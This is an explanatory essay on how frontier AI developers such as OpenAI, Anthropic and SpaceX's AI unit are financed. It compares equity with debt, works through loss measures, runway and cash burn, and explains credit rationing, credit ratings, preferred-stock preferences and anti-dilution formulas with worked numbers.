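# Equity versus debt in the financing of frontier AI developers, and what the mix means for their risk

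## What frontier developers spend, and what shareholders and lenders are owed

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the best-known companies that do little else. Google and Meta also train such models and can pay for them with advertising revenue. The developer formerly known as xAI is now part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company.

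OpenAI and Anthropic had no older business to draw on. For most of their history they have spent much more than their customers paid them, and outsiders have supplied the difference through equity or debt. Debt is a fixed claim that the company must pay on set dates. Equity is an ownership share, and its holders receive only what is left after all fixed claims are paid. Developers have raised most of their money as equity, a good part of it from cloud and chip companies that also sell to them, and have borrowed little directly. They have also signed long contracts for computing power, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, that oblige them to pay much as a loan would.

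Whether that is a cautious way to finance a company depends partly on how quickly it spends the money, and partly on the order in which shareholders and lenders are paid if the money is not earned back.

### Where the money goes

Frontier developers spend most of their money on computing power. They use it to train models, to run the experiments that lead up to them, and to serve customers, which means running a finished model each time somebody sends a request. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while the cost of serving rises with use. The other large expense is staff, whom developers pay partly in shares.

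The breakdown of spending is clearest for OpenAI in 2025, because Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published the main lines of its audited accounts. Revenue was $13.07bn and costs were $34bn. Of those costs, $19.18bn went to research and development, $7.5bn to cost of revenue (chiefly serving its models), $5.73bn to sales and marketing, and $1.57bn to administration. OpenAI paid half of its total spending, $17.2bn, to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier. Of that, $10.59bn was for research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training. That leaves about $8.6bn of research spending for researchers' pay and any other suppliers.

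OpenAI spent more on research in 2025 than it earned in revenue, and research accounted for most of its operating loss. Without any research spending, it would still have lost about $1.7bn on its operations, because serving, marketing and administration together cost $14.8bn. The operating loss rose from $8.78bn in 2024 to $20.92bn in 2025, even though revenue grew about 3.5-fold and costs less than threefold, because costs started from a much higher base.

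Anthropic's serving costs look lighter than OpenAI's. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts them at $2.4bn for the first half of 2026, against revenue of about $16.3bn. The S-1 is the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile that draws on the same filing, puts total computing and infrastructure costs at $18.8bn for the first nine months of the year and $9.9bn for the third quarter, which implies about $8.9bn for the first half. Most of that half's computing spending therefore went to something other than answering customers' requests. Kahn's figure for research computing alone is $9.7bn, which is more than Sacra's implied total, so the two sources must count computing costs differently. The comparison with OpenAI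 is also uncertain, because companies have some freedom to decide which costs count as serving.

### Why the costs come first

Developers pay to train a model before it earns any revenue, and American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense of the year in which it happens. Suppose a developer spends $2bn training a model in one year. The next year the model brings in $5bn after serving costs, while the developer spends $8bn on its successor. The company reports a $3bn loss that year, even though the first model has earned more than twice its training cost. Optimists about the industry emphasize the first model's profit, but a developer cannot easily stop there and collect it, because customers move to whichever rival trained the next model. In practice, the developer has to spend the $8bn to keep earning the $5bn.

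Developers also have to order computing capacity early, because data centres take years to build and late orders cost more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended S-1, in which the company attributes its third-quarter 2026 loss primarily to $5.0bn of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0bn of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under Anthropic's multi-year contracts, according to the filing. Ordering early is cheaper per unit but riskier, because demand may not materialise. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, Kahn reports, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

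### Operating loss, net loss and cash burn

Three measures of loss circulate, and they can differ by a factor of a hundred.

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including research and staff. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments the company has issued or holds. Cash burn is a company's cash spending minus its cash receipts in a period. It can differ from the operating loss because some costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and because some payments become expenses only later. A company that buys a data centre, for example, pays for it now but spreads the cost over the years of its use.

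According to Sacra, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26bn, a net loss of $104bn and a positive operating cash flow of $6.6bn in the first nine months of 2026. Most of the net loss, $94.3bn, was a non-cash charge from revaluing convertible notes (loans meant to turn into shares) and similar instruments as the company's own value rose. The cash flow was better than the operating result partly because share-based pay and the donation charge used no cash that year. But operating cash flow leaves out spending on buildings and equipment, so it makes the finances of any company that is building look stronger than they are.

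Journalists confuse operating losses, net losses and cash burn. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses*, describes Anthropic as burning cash and losing $42bn in 2025. The same article gives an operating loss of $8.06bn for that year, and Sacra puts the operating cash outflow for the first nine months at only about $2bn. The $42bn must therefore be a net loss, most of it very likely from revaluation. OpenAI's 2025 losses are easy to confuse in the same way. Its operating loss was $20.92bn, and its net loss was $60.35bn after a $41.55bn revaluation, or $38.53bn excluding the share assigned to other holders. Zitron's headline calculation of a near-eightfold increase uses the $38.53bn figure.

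Companies publish adjusted operating results that leave out stock-based pay and sometimes other items. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) labels the company's loss for the third quarter of 2026 as adjusted, whereas Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) gives the same $10.9bn as simply the operating loss, up from $10.1bn in the second quarter. With stock pay included, the loss was about $13.5bn, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The $2.6bn difference is a real cost to shareholders, who end up with a smaller percentage of the company, but it does not shorten the time until the company runs out of cash.

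Whether a developer is unprofitable depends on the measure and the period. Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974m, in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*), but a larger loss in the first quarter left it with an operating loss of $693m for the first half. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567m, including stock pay and the donation charge. Without those two costs, the quarter was profitable, with an adjusted margin of 15%, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That margin is a profit of about $2.5bn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable because of its first-half cash flow of $3.9bn. That is true of its cash flow but not of its operating profit.

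No choice of measure rescues OpenAI in the same way. Its third-quarter loss was larger than its revenue with or without stock pay.

### Runway, and the latest figures

Runway is the time until a company runs out of cash. It equals cash in hand divided by the rate of cash burn. A company with $60bn that burns $20bn a year has a runway of three years.

OpenAI ended 2025 with just over $50bn of assets, including roughly $25bn in cash. Dina writes that it now expects to burn $45bn in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, which implies an earlier forecast of about $25bn. The opening cash would have lasted a year at the forecast rate, but at the new rate it lasts under seven months, or a little longer because spending sped up in the second half. New money, or other assets turned into cash, had to cover the rest of the year. OpenAI expects to burn another $40bn in 2027, even though it expects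 revenue to triple from $35bn to about $105bn. At that rate, the $20bn it is now trying to raise from investors would cover six months.

OpenAI's cash burn may continue after 2027. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a July presentation that projected negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending), or cash burn, of $278bn over 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, the $85bn expected for 2026 and 2027 would leave $193bn for the following three years, or about $64bn a year. The total may not hold, because OpenAI had already lowered it from $305bn in May, and the estimate of cash burn for 2026 has since risen.

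Anthropic's position is easier. At the end of September it held $95.6bn in cash and $36.3bn in short-term investments. The $146.6bn of "liquidity" in press reports also counts an unused credit line, which a runway calculation should exclude because the company would have to borrow the money. In November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received, before fees, about $91.6bn from its stock market listing and another $26.0bn from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141bn before then and still had $131bn. Because its operating cash flow is positive, dividing its cash by its burn rate gives no meaningful runway figure, though this could change quickly because the company has about $895bn of purchase and lease commitments ahead of it.

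SpaceX is harder to compare with the other two. Its AI segment, now named Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56bn in the third quarter, up from $813m a year earlier, and capital spending of $16.44bn, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases and reported deals with Anthropic and Google among the sources of that revenue, so some of SpaceX's AI sales are costs for another frontier developer. The operating profit in Gerut's title is for SpaceX as a whole, including satellites, so it doesn't show whether the AI segment makes money.

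| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX's AI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, Q3 2026 | about $10bn | $16.96bn | $7.56bn |
| Operating result, Q3 2026, with stock pay | loss of about $13.5bn | loss of $567m | SpaceX as a whole: profit |
| Adjusted operating result, Q3 2026 | loss of about $10.9bn | profit of about $2.5bn | – |
| Cash burn | $45bn expected in 2026, $40bn in 2027 | operating cash flow of +$6.6bn, January to September 2026, before capital spending | capital spending of $16.44bn in Q3 2026 |
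| Cash in hand | roughly $25bn, end of 2025 | $131.9bn with short-term investments, 30 September 2026; about $117.6bn more raised in November | part of SpaceX's cash |
| Sources | Dina, EconoTimes, Zitron | Rijo, Nolan, Sacra, Anthropic | EconoTimes, Gerut |

### What a lender and a shareholder receive

A company that burns cash has to keep selling claims on itself, and the two basic claims behave very differently when things go badly. Let V be what the company is worth on the day of reckoning, and D what it owes its lenders. The lenders receive min(V, D), the smaller of the two numbers. The shareholders receive max(V − D, 0), which is whatever remains, or nothing. The two always add up to V. With D = 40, in billions of dollars:

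| Company worth V | Lenders receive | Shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

When the company's value halves from 100 to 50, the lenders lose nothing and the shareholders lose five sixths of their stake. Without debt, they would have lost half. Debt also magnifies their gains. If V doubles to 200, the lenders still receive 40, while the shareholders' part grows from 60 to 160. The lenders lose money only in the last row, where the shareholders have nothing left.

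The zero in the shareholders' formula represents limited liability. At V = 20, the company falls 20 short of its debts. The shareholders lose what they invested but don't owe the difference, so the lenders absorb it. Lenders accept this risk when they make the loan and charge for it.

Lenders also rank among themselves, in an order called seniority. If the debt of 40 consists of a senior loan of 25 and a junior loan of 15, and V is 30, the senior lender receives 25 and the junior lender receives 5. If V is 20, the senior lender receives all of it. A lender may also hold security, a right to particular assets such as chips or buildings, which puts it ahead of the others in claiming those assets. Ordinary shareholders come last, behind holders of preferred stock, who usually have a right to be repaid first. A supplier with an unpaid bill is also a creditor and comes ahead of every shareholder.

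The mix of all these claims is the company's capital structure. A common measure of it is debt as a share of value, D ÷ V, which is 40% in the first row of the table, 80% in the second and 200% in the third. Debt is the same in all three rows, and the ratio rises because V falls. For a frontier developer, V is mostly a guess about revenue years away, so bad news alone can make a ratio that looks modest today alarming.

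The formulas leave out when money has to be repaid. Lenders can demand repayment on a set date if the contract provides for it, but shareholders cannot. The company in the earlier example, with $60bn in cash and a burn of $20bn a year, could raise another $40bn in either way. If it sells shares, it has $100bn, enough for five years. If it borrows the $40bn for three years at 10% interest, its annual burn rises to $24bn, and after three years it has $28bn left and a $40bn loan to repay. It may still be worth far more than it owes, but it has to borrow again or sell shares before the loan is due.

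## Why lenders hold back from companies without profits

Modigliani and Miller (1958) proved in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment* that, under certain conditions, a company's value does not depend on whether it borrows or sells shares. Economists still start from this result, because anyone who thinks the mix of debt and equity matters has to say which condition fails.

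The proof relies on investors being able to borrow for themselves. The company worth 100 that owes 40 has shares worth 60, so a tenth of them costs 6. An investor could instead buy a tenth of an identical company without debt for 10, using 6 of her own money and a personal loan of 4. If both companies double in value, the first stake is worth a tenth of 160, which is 16, and the second is worth 20 less the loan, also 16. If both halve, each stake leaves her with 1. (This ignores interest on both debts.) Stakes that pay the same must cost the same, so the two companies must be worth the same.

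Debt looks cheaper than equity because lenders accept a lower return than shareholders do. But borrowing makes the remaining shares riskier, so shareholders expect a higher return. If a business returns 10% a year and is financed with 40% debt at 5% interest and 60% equity, its shareholders will expect about 13.3%, and the average return across debt and equity is still 10%.

Fifty years later, CFO magazine listed the paper's conditions as perfect markets, no taxes and no bankruptcy costs. In a perfect market, among other things, lenders know as much about a company as its managers do. None of these conditions holds for a frontier developer.

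Taxes normally favour debt. American companies deduct interest from their taxable profit but can't deduct dividends, so at the 21% federal rate a profitable company that pays $1bn of interest saves $210m. OpenAI has no profit to deduct interest from. It can carry losses forward to profitable years, but it already has plenty of them, so further deductions are worth less to it.

Bankruptcy costs make debt less attractive. Failure itself reduces a company's value, as engineers leave, customers switch to rivals, and lawyers collect fees. If this destroys a third of the value of a company worth 30, lenders who are owed 40 get 20 instead of 30. An airline's lenders can take its aircraft and sell them to another airline, but a frontier developer's main assets are its staff, who can resign, and a model that newer ones will soon overtake. It also rents most of its computing power. In June 2026, *OpenAI's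 light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) put OpenAI's capital spending at $46m a quarter and its debt at zero. The two figures are connected, because a company that buys so little equipment has little to offer a lender as security.

### What a lender has to charge

Suppose a company has a 70% chance of repaying a one-year loan, the lender recovers nothing if the company defaults, and safe government bonds pay 4%. To match the bonds' return on average, the lender must charge an interest rate r at which its average repayment per dollar lent, 0.7 × (1 + r), equals $1.04. That rate is 1.04 ÷ 0.7 − 1, or about 49%.

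Collateral changes this a lot. If the lender can seize assets and sell them for 60 cents per dollar lent, the condition becomes 0.7 × (1 + r) + 0.3 × 0.6 = 1.04, and the rate falls to about 23%. The same calculation for safer borrowers gives:

| Chance of repayment | Break-even rate, nothing recovered | Break-even rate, 60 cents recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 7% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 9% |
| 70% | 49% | 23% |

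These are minimum rates because they assume a lender who doesn't mind risk and only wants to match the bonds on average. Most lenders want more than that. The safe rate has also risen, with ten-year US government bonds yielding close to 5.17% in late September 2026 (后, 2026, *AI企业融资成本随美债水涨船高，债务风险几何？*). At that rate, the bottom row becomes about 50% and 25%.

The 49% rate, however, assumes the whole risk of failure falls in a single year. If the 30% chance of failure instead applies to the full term of a three-year loan with one payment at the end, the lender needs about $1.61 back per dollar, or roughly 17% a year. Some companies can pay that, but a developer that is burning cash can do so only if others invest later.

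Shareholders can accept much worse odds than lenders can. Suppose a company needs 100 and has a 30% chance of becoming worth 500 and a 70% chance of becoming worth nothing. Shareholders who put in the 100 would get back 150 on average. A lender would have to charge 247% interest to earn about 4% on average, collecting 347 of the 500 if the company succeeded and nothing if it failed. A loan on those terms would be so much like equity that the company may as well sell shares.

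### Why a higher offer may not help

The arithmetic so far assumes that the interest rate doesn't affect the borrower's chance of repayment. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981), in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information*, dropped that assumption. They argue that a higher rate makes a lender's customers riskier, because it drives away safer borrowers (adverse selection) and encourages the rest to take on riskier projects (the incentive effect). Past some point, raising the rate therefore reduces what the lender earns.

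Suppose ten borrowers each want $100. Eight have projects certain to return $115. The other two have projects that have an 80% chance of returning $130 and otherwise return nothing. The lender can't tell which borrowers are which. At 15% interest all ten borrow, and the lender collects $1,104 on average for the $1,000 it lent. At 20% the eight safe borrowers drop out, because they would owe more than their projects return, and the lender collects an average of $96 for each $100 it lends to the other two. So the lender keeps its rate at 15%. If it has only $600 to lend, it turns four borrowers away. It also refuses a rejected borrower who offers to pay 20%, since only a risky borrower would make that offer.

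Some borrowers can't get a loan at any interest rate, which economists call credit rationing. A developer without profits is likely to be among them. Its managers know much more than a bank does about how the next model is turning out, so if they offer to pay 20% interest, the bank can't easily tell whether they are confident or desperate.

Selling shares can get around the problem. *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing* (Stiglitz, 1995) notes later findings that the rationing in the 1981 model disappears if entrepreneurs can sell shares. In that model, unlike the example above, all projects have the same average return and differ only in risk. A tenth of any project is therefore worth the same on average, so an investor doesn't need to know how risky the project is.

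But selling shares has an information problem too. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf (1984), in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have*, studied managers who know what their company is worth when investors don't. Suppose investors value a company at 100 because it is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50. It needs 100 for a project that will be worth 110. If it sells shares at a price that is fair on average, existing shareholders keep about 52% of the enlarged company. If the company is worth 150, their stake comes to 136, less than the 150 they have without the project, so the managers pass up a good investment. If it is worth 50, their stake comes to 84, so the managers sell. Investors work this out, treat a sale of shares as bad news and cut the price. A loan of 100 avoids this problem, because the company will be worth at least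 160 after investing and can repay in either case.

This reasoning leads to the pecking order: companies should spend their own earnings first, borrow next, and sell shares only as a last resort. Frontier developers have done nearly the reverse, and many other companies also depart from it. Frank and Goyal (2003), in *Testing the Pecking Order Theory of Capital Structure*, studied listed American companies from 1971 to 1998 and found that share issues tracked their need for outside money more closely than borrowing did. Fama and French (2005), in *Financing Decisions*, estimated that more than half of companies' yearly decisions about shares between 1973 and 2002 went against the pecking order. The best evidence on research spending comes from Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*. They found that research spending at young American high-tech companies rose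 and fell with cash flow and with money from selling shares, but they found no significant effect of either at mature ones.

Much of this is compatible with the theory, because the loan in the example was safe. If the company might be worth nothing after investing, the value of a loan also depends on what the managers know, and borrowing loses most of its advantage. Shares are hard to price when outsiders can't judge a company's average prospects, while loans are hard to price when they can't judge how widely its results might vary, because a lender bears the bad outcomes and gets nothing extra from the good ones. I think the second kind of doubt is larger for frontier developers. Investors can see their revenue growing, but the possible outcomes range from failure to a company worth trillions of dollars, and managers can widen that range by ordering more computing power.

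AI developers also sell shares because investors have been paying high prices for them, which eases the worry about selling too cheaply that managers have in Myers and Majluf's model. When Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5tn, its existing shareholders gave up only a small percentage of the company for more money than most lenders would have considered lending.

### xAI, which did borrow

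xAI put the theory to the test by borrowing while it was losing money. In June 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley arranged $5bn of debt for it. According to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*, the floating-rate part cost 7 percentage points over the benchmark rate and the fixed-rate notes yielded roughly 12%. Even at those rates, demand was modest by the standards of the market for junk debt, which is debt too risky to count as investment grade.

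If the safe rate is 4%, a lender earning a 12% yield breaks even at a 7% chance of default within the year if it recovers nothing, or about 15% if it recovers 60 cents per dollar. Lenders also want a reward for taking risk, so they probably thought default was less likely than that, and they were certainly not pricing in a 30% chance of failure within a year.

Bloomberg reported that month that xAI was burning about $1bn of cash a month, so the $5bn would have lasted about five months. Interest at 12% came to some $600m a year, little more than two weeks of that spending. xAI could afford the interest, but repaying the principal was harder because it had no profits to repay it with. SpaceX later reported that its AI segment, which includes the social network X, made an operating loss of $6.36bn in 2025. The segment's adjusted EBITDA, a rough measure of earnings before interest, tax and the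 cost of wearing out equipment, was minus $1.24bn.

xAI had also taken on older debt when it bought X in March 2025. Musk had borrowed about $12.5bn to buy the network, then called Twitter, in 2022, and the banks behind that loan spent years unable to sell it on to investors. Together with the $5bn, that makes $17.5bn, which is the amount SpaceX repaid after it acquired xAI in February 2026. Most of the "xAI debt" in press reports therefore paid for a social network and had nothing to do with training models.

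SpaceX funded the repayment with a bridge loan, a short-term loan that covers a company until it raises long-term financing. Five banks lent it $20bn until September 2027, at an effective rate of 4.58% at the end of March. The Next Web puts the new interest bill at around $900m a year, roughly half the old one, which implies an average rate of about 10% on the old debt.

The lenders of 2025 collected a high rate for less than a year and got all their money back. It is doubtful that the debt "worked" in any wider sense, because the AI business never repaid it. When SpaceX refinanced the loans, that business's losses were growing, with an operating loss of $2.47bn in the first quarter of 2026, against $936m a year earlier. But the borrower was now SpaceX, whose satellite internet unit, Starlink, had an operating profit of $4.42bn in 2025.

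xAI's debt came to depend on both Starlink's profits and new shareholders, and a developer on its own has only the new shareholders. With the AI unit included, SpaceX's three segments together made an operating loss of about $2.6bn in 2025, and its cash fell by $8.9bn in the first quarter of 2026. The banks were also lending against a stock market listing in which SpaceX hoped to raise up to $75bn, and the loan's terms required it to use some of the proceeds for repayment. All five banks appear among the lead managers in SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors*. They could therefore expect large fees from the listing, so the 4.58% rate may be lower than the risk alone would justify.

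SpaceX has since borrowed much more easily. It promised in its listing documents to keep an investment-grade rating, received one from all three major agencies, and sold $25bn of bonds in June, according to *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级* (董, 2026). The bonds soon fell in price. SpaceX also had about $9bn of other financings, some of them sale-and-leaseback deals on AI infrastructure that accounting rules treat as loans.

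### Bank credit lines

OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with banks mainly through revolving credit lines. A revolving line is a bank's commitment to lend up to a set amount on request. The company can draw on the line, repay it and draw on it again, whereas an ordinary loan has to be repaid in fixed instalments (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic raises $2.5B in debt to finance growth investments*, 2025). The company usually pays a small fee on the unused part. The line works like insurance against a bad month, such as when a funding round closes late.

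OpenAI got a $4bn credit line in October 2024, with an option to add $2bn, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. At the rate OpenAI expects to burn cash in 2026, $4bn would last about a month. Anthropic's first credit line, in May 2025, was for $2.5bn over five years. By September 2026 it had a $15bn line led by Morgan Stanley.

In July 2026 Bank of America gave OpenAI a $520m credit line, its first loan to the company. The loan made the bank one of OpenAI's largest lenders, a source told Reuters (*BofA extends first US$520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026), but it would cover only about four days of OpenAI's expected spending. The bank was also hoping for a role in OpenAI's stock market listing. Fees on the largest listings run to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a bank hoping to earn some of them can afford to lend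 cheaply.

This helps explain the terms of Anthropic's $15bn line, which are very different from xAI's. 董 reports that the interest is 0.75 percentage points over the benchmark if Anthropic has an A rating and 1.25 points if it has BBB−, the lowest investment grade. The banks hold guarantees and collateral until at least two of the three major agencies rate the company investment grade. They were also lending to a company whose cash and short-term investments were almost nine times the size of the line.

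Credit lines are imperfect insurance. Banks can usually refuse to lend once a company has broken a condition in the contract, such as keeping a minimum level of cash, and companies tend to break these conditions just when they need the money.

Anthropic also owed Amazon $6.2bn in convertible notes at the end of June. The *Financial Times* said the company had no debt on its balance sheet at that date, presumably because it expected the notes to turn into shares.

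### What it costs to have no credit rating

Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to default. Grades from AAA down to BBB− are investment grade, and BB+ and below are speculative grade, or junk. Many insurers and pension funds buy mostly or only investment-grade debt, so a company rated below BBB− loses access to most of the market. Radar Digital's *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts* (2026) puts the investment-grade corporate market at $8.6tn.

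As of late November, none of the three major rating agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, had rated Anthropic or OpenAI. Bankers for both companies have been pressing for investment-grade ratings (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs*). They were aiming for BBB−, the grade S&P gives the software and cloud company Oracle (鲍, *OpenAI与Anthropic游说标普争取BBB-评级*). Oracle made an operating profit of more than $20bn in the year to May 2026, but S&P cut it to BBB− because of its $168bn of debt, negative free cash flow and data centre leases. Anthropic and OpenAI have far less debt than Oracle, but they don't have its profits.

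Anthropic does have one rating from a smaller agency, KBRA. EconoTimes' *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating as Bloomberg Details $60 Billion Chip Financing* (2026) reported that KBRA rated the company BB+, one step below investment grade, in June 2026. KBRA had limited information, which included revenue, adjusted operating income and some company forecasts but not free cash flow. It used a risk score in place of a full financial model.

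The rating applied to about $4.4bn of junior debt in a $35bn deal to finance chips for Anthropic. Broadcom, which co-designs the chips, guaranteed the rest. Investors got about 8.5% on the junior debt and 5.75% on the guaranteed debt, the *Financial Times* found. The 2.75-point gap adds $275m a year in interest for every $10bn borrowed. It reflects more than Anthropic's credit risk, because the junior lenders are also repaid after the others. Still, it is far below xAI's 7 points over the benchmark.

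Broadcom's own loans to Anthropic are a second example of what lenders charge. Under an agreement for up to $42bn of notes that cover chip rent, Anthropic pays 9% interest, or 13% on notes issued while it is in breach of the terms (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. The notes can convert into shares, which is worth something to Broadcom, so an ordinary loan on the same terms would probably cost more than 9%.

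Opinions differ on what ratings the major agencies will give. Managers of large bond funds expect Anthropic to be rated in the BB range, just below investment grade, according to Radar Digital, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, thinks Anthropic's current borrowing would support an investment-grade rating, but that the outcome depends on how the agencies treat its payment commitments, short history and circular dealings with suppliers. AIR Platforms, a start-up that uses AI to rate companies, rates Anthropic as investment grade and OpenAI below it, according to Forbes Türkiye's *Yapay zeka destekli girişimden OpenAI ve Anthropic’e kredi notu* (2026).

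OpenAI plans to use the debt markets anyway, though Dina writes that its lack of a credit rating makes borrowing expensive. The interest would be bearable, since borrowing $20bn at xAI's 12% would add $2.4bn a year, or about 6%, to the cash burn OpenAI expects for 2027. Finding lenders would be harder, because xAI struggled to attract them for $5bn at the same rate.

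## Selling shares: preferred stock, convertible notes and dilution

Because lenders ask so much of companies without profits, frontier developers have raised most of their money from shareholders. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, it sells shares privately in funding rounds, which are usually lettered in order. Anthropic reached Series H in May 2026. Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred stock, which gives them extra rights, rather than the ordinary shares that founders and employees hold. They sometimes also buy convertible notes, which start out as loans.

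A company's charter sets out the rights of its shares. Many American start-ups adapt a template from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors in young companies. Under this template, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, the voting, dividend and repayment rights of ordinary shares are subject to those of the preferred stock. The template is intended as a starting point, so real charters differ from it.

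### What preferred stock adds to an ordinary share

A liquidation preference gives investors the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or wound up. With the usual "1x" preference, investors can either take back what they paid or convert into ordinary shares and take their percentage of the proceeds.

Suppose investors pay 20 for a fifth of a company. The post-money valuation, which is the value a round implies with the new money included, is then 100. If a buyer later pays V for the company and it has no debts, these investors receive min(V, max(20, 0.2 × V)):

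| Sale price V | Preferred investors receive | Ordinary shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40, by converting | 160 |
| 100 | 20, either way | 80 |
| 50 | 20, by taking the preference | 30 |
| 15 | 15, by taking the preference | 0 |

Preferred stock pays like a loan if the company does badly and like an ordinary share if it does well. If investors paid 20 for preferred stock that converts into a fifth of the company, they receive 20 whether the company sells for 100 or for 50. The ordinary shareholders receive 80 in the first case and 30 in the second, a drop of more than 60%. Preferred stock is still equity, because its holders usually can't demand their money back on a set date.

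The preference also makes valuations overstate what a company is worth. The figure of 100 comes from multiplying the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares, although ordinary shares lack the preference and are worth less.

The distortion was modest for Anthropic. In May it raised $65bn at a post-money valuation of $965bn. Series H-1 shares made up $41.29bn of that $65bn, and Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists them with a 1x preference. Suppose the whole $65bn carried that preference and a buyer then paid about $480bn for the company, half the valuation. The Series H investors would take back their $65bn instead of a proportional $32bn share of the price, and everyone else would receive about 7% less than if those investors held ordinary shares.

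Investors may also pay in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40bn to Anthropic, with $10bn payable at once and $30bn only if Anthropic met certain milestones (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Rijo found that Google can tie the $30bn to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the contracts it filed with the S-1. By the end of June, Amazon had put $5bn into each of Series G and Series H, and another $15bn remained available under its agreement (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option*). Amazon's later payments depend partly on computing capacity. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power.

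Conditional investment is a poor safeguard against disappointing revenue. If Anthropic misses the targets, Google can withhold its $30bn just when Anthropic most needs the money.

Some charters also penalise investors who stop investing. The NVCA template's sample "pay-to-play" clause converts some or all of an investor's preferred stock into ordinary shares if they don't put a specified amount into certain later rounds.

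### Protection against a down round

A down round is a sale of new shares at a lower price than in the previous round. Preferred investors usually have an anti-dilution right that gives them more ordinary shares if this happens. Each preferred share converts into its original price divided by a conversion price. The two prices are the same at first, so one preferred share becomes one ordinary share. A down round lowers the conversion price, most often by the weighted-average formula:

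CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

- CP1 is the conversion price before the down round, and CP2 is the price after it.
- A is the number of shares before the round, usually including those that options and preferred stock could turn into.
- B is the number of shares the new money would have bought at the old price, CP1.
- C is the number of shares it actually buys.

Suppose an investor paid $5bn for 100m preferred shares at $50 each, in a company with 1,000m shares. The company then runs short of money and has to raise another $5bn at $25 a share. The new money buys 200m shares, where it would have bought 100m at the old price. The investor's conversion price falls to $50 × (1,000 + 100) ÷ (1,000 + 200), or $45.83. The investor's stake now converts into $5bn ÷ $45.83, or about 109m ordinary shares.

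With the formula, the investor's stake falls from 10% of the company to 9% instead of 8.3%. But the nine million extra shares are worth only about $227m at the new price, while the original stake has lost $2.5bn in value.

A harsher and rarer clause, the full ratchet, lowers the conversion price all the way to $25. The investor would then hold 200m shares, and the stake of those holding the other 900m old shares would fall from 90% to 69%, compared with 74% under the weighted average. New investors dislike ratchets too, because they get a smaller stake for their money.

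Weighted-average clauses give investors very little protection when the down round is small compared with the company. OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026 at a post-money valuation of $852bn. Suppose it then had to raise $20bn at half that share price. If shares are counted in units worth $1bn at the March price, OpenAI would have 852 before the round and would issue 40 new ones, whereas $20bn would have bought only 20 at the March price. The conversion price would be multiplied by 872 ÷ 892, a fall of 2.2%. Whatever terms OpenAI's investors actually have, a standard clause would leave them bearing nearly all of a 50% fall, because it compensates them for the cheap new shares and hardly at all for the company's lower value.

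Charters usually exempt some share issues, such as those for employee stock plans, from the anti-dilution formula. In Anthropic's charter before its listing, that exemption depended on approval from a director elected by the preferred shareholders. If the director didn't approve a new option plan, for example, the anti-dilution provisions applied (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

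### A smaller percentage is not a smaller stake

Dilution is the fall in existing holders' percentage ownership when a company issues new shares. If a company raises M at a post-money valuation of P, the new holders own M ÷ P of it, and each earlier holder's percentage is multiplied by 1 − M ÷ P.

| Round | Raised | Post-money valuation | New holders own | Earlier holders keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
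| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122bn | $852bn | 14.3% | 85.7% of their percentage |
| Anthropic Series G, February 2026 | $30bn | $380bn | 7.9% | 92.1% |
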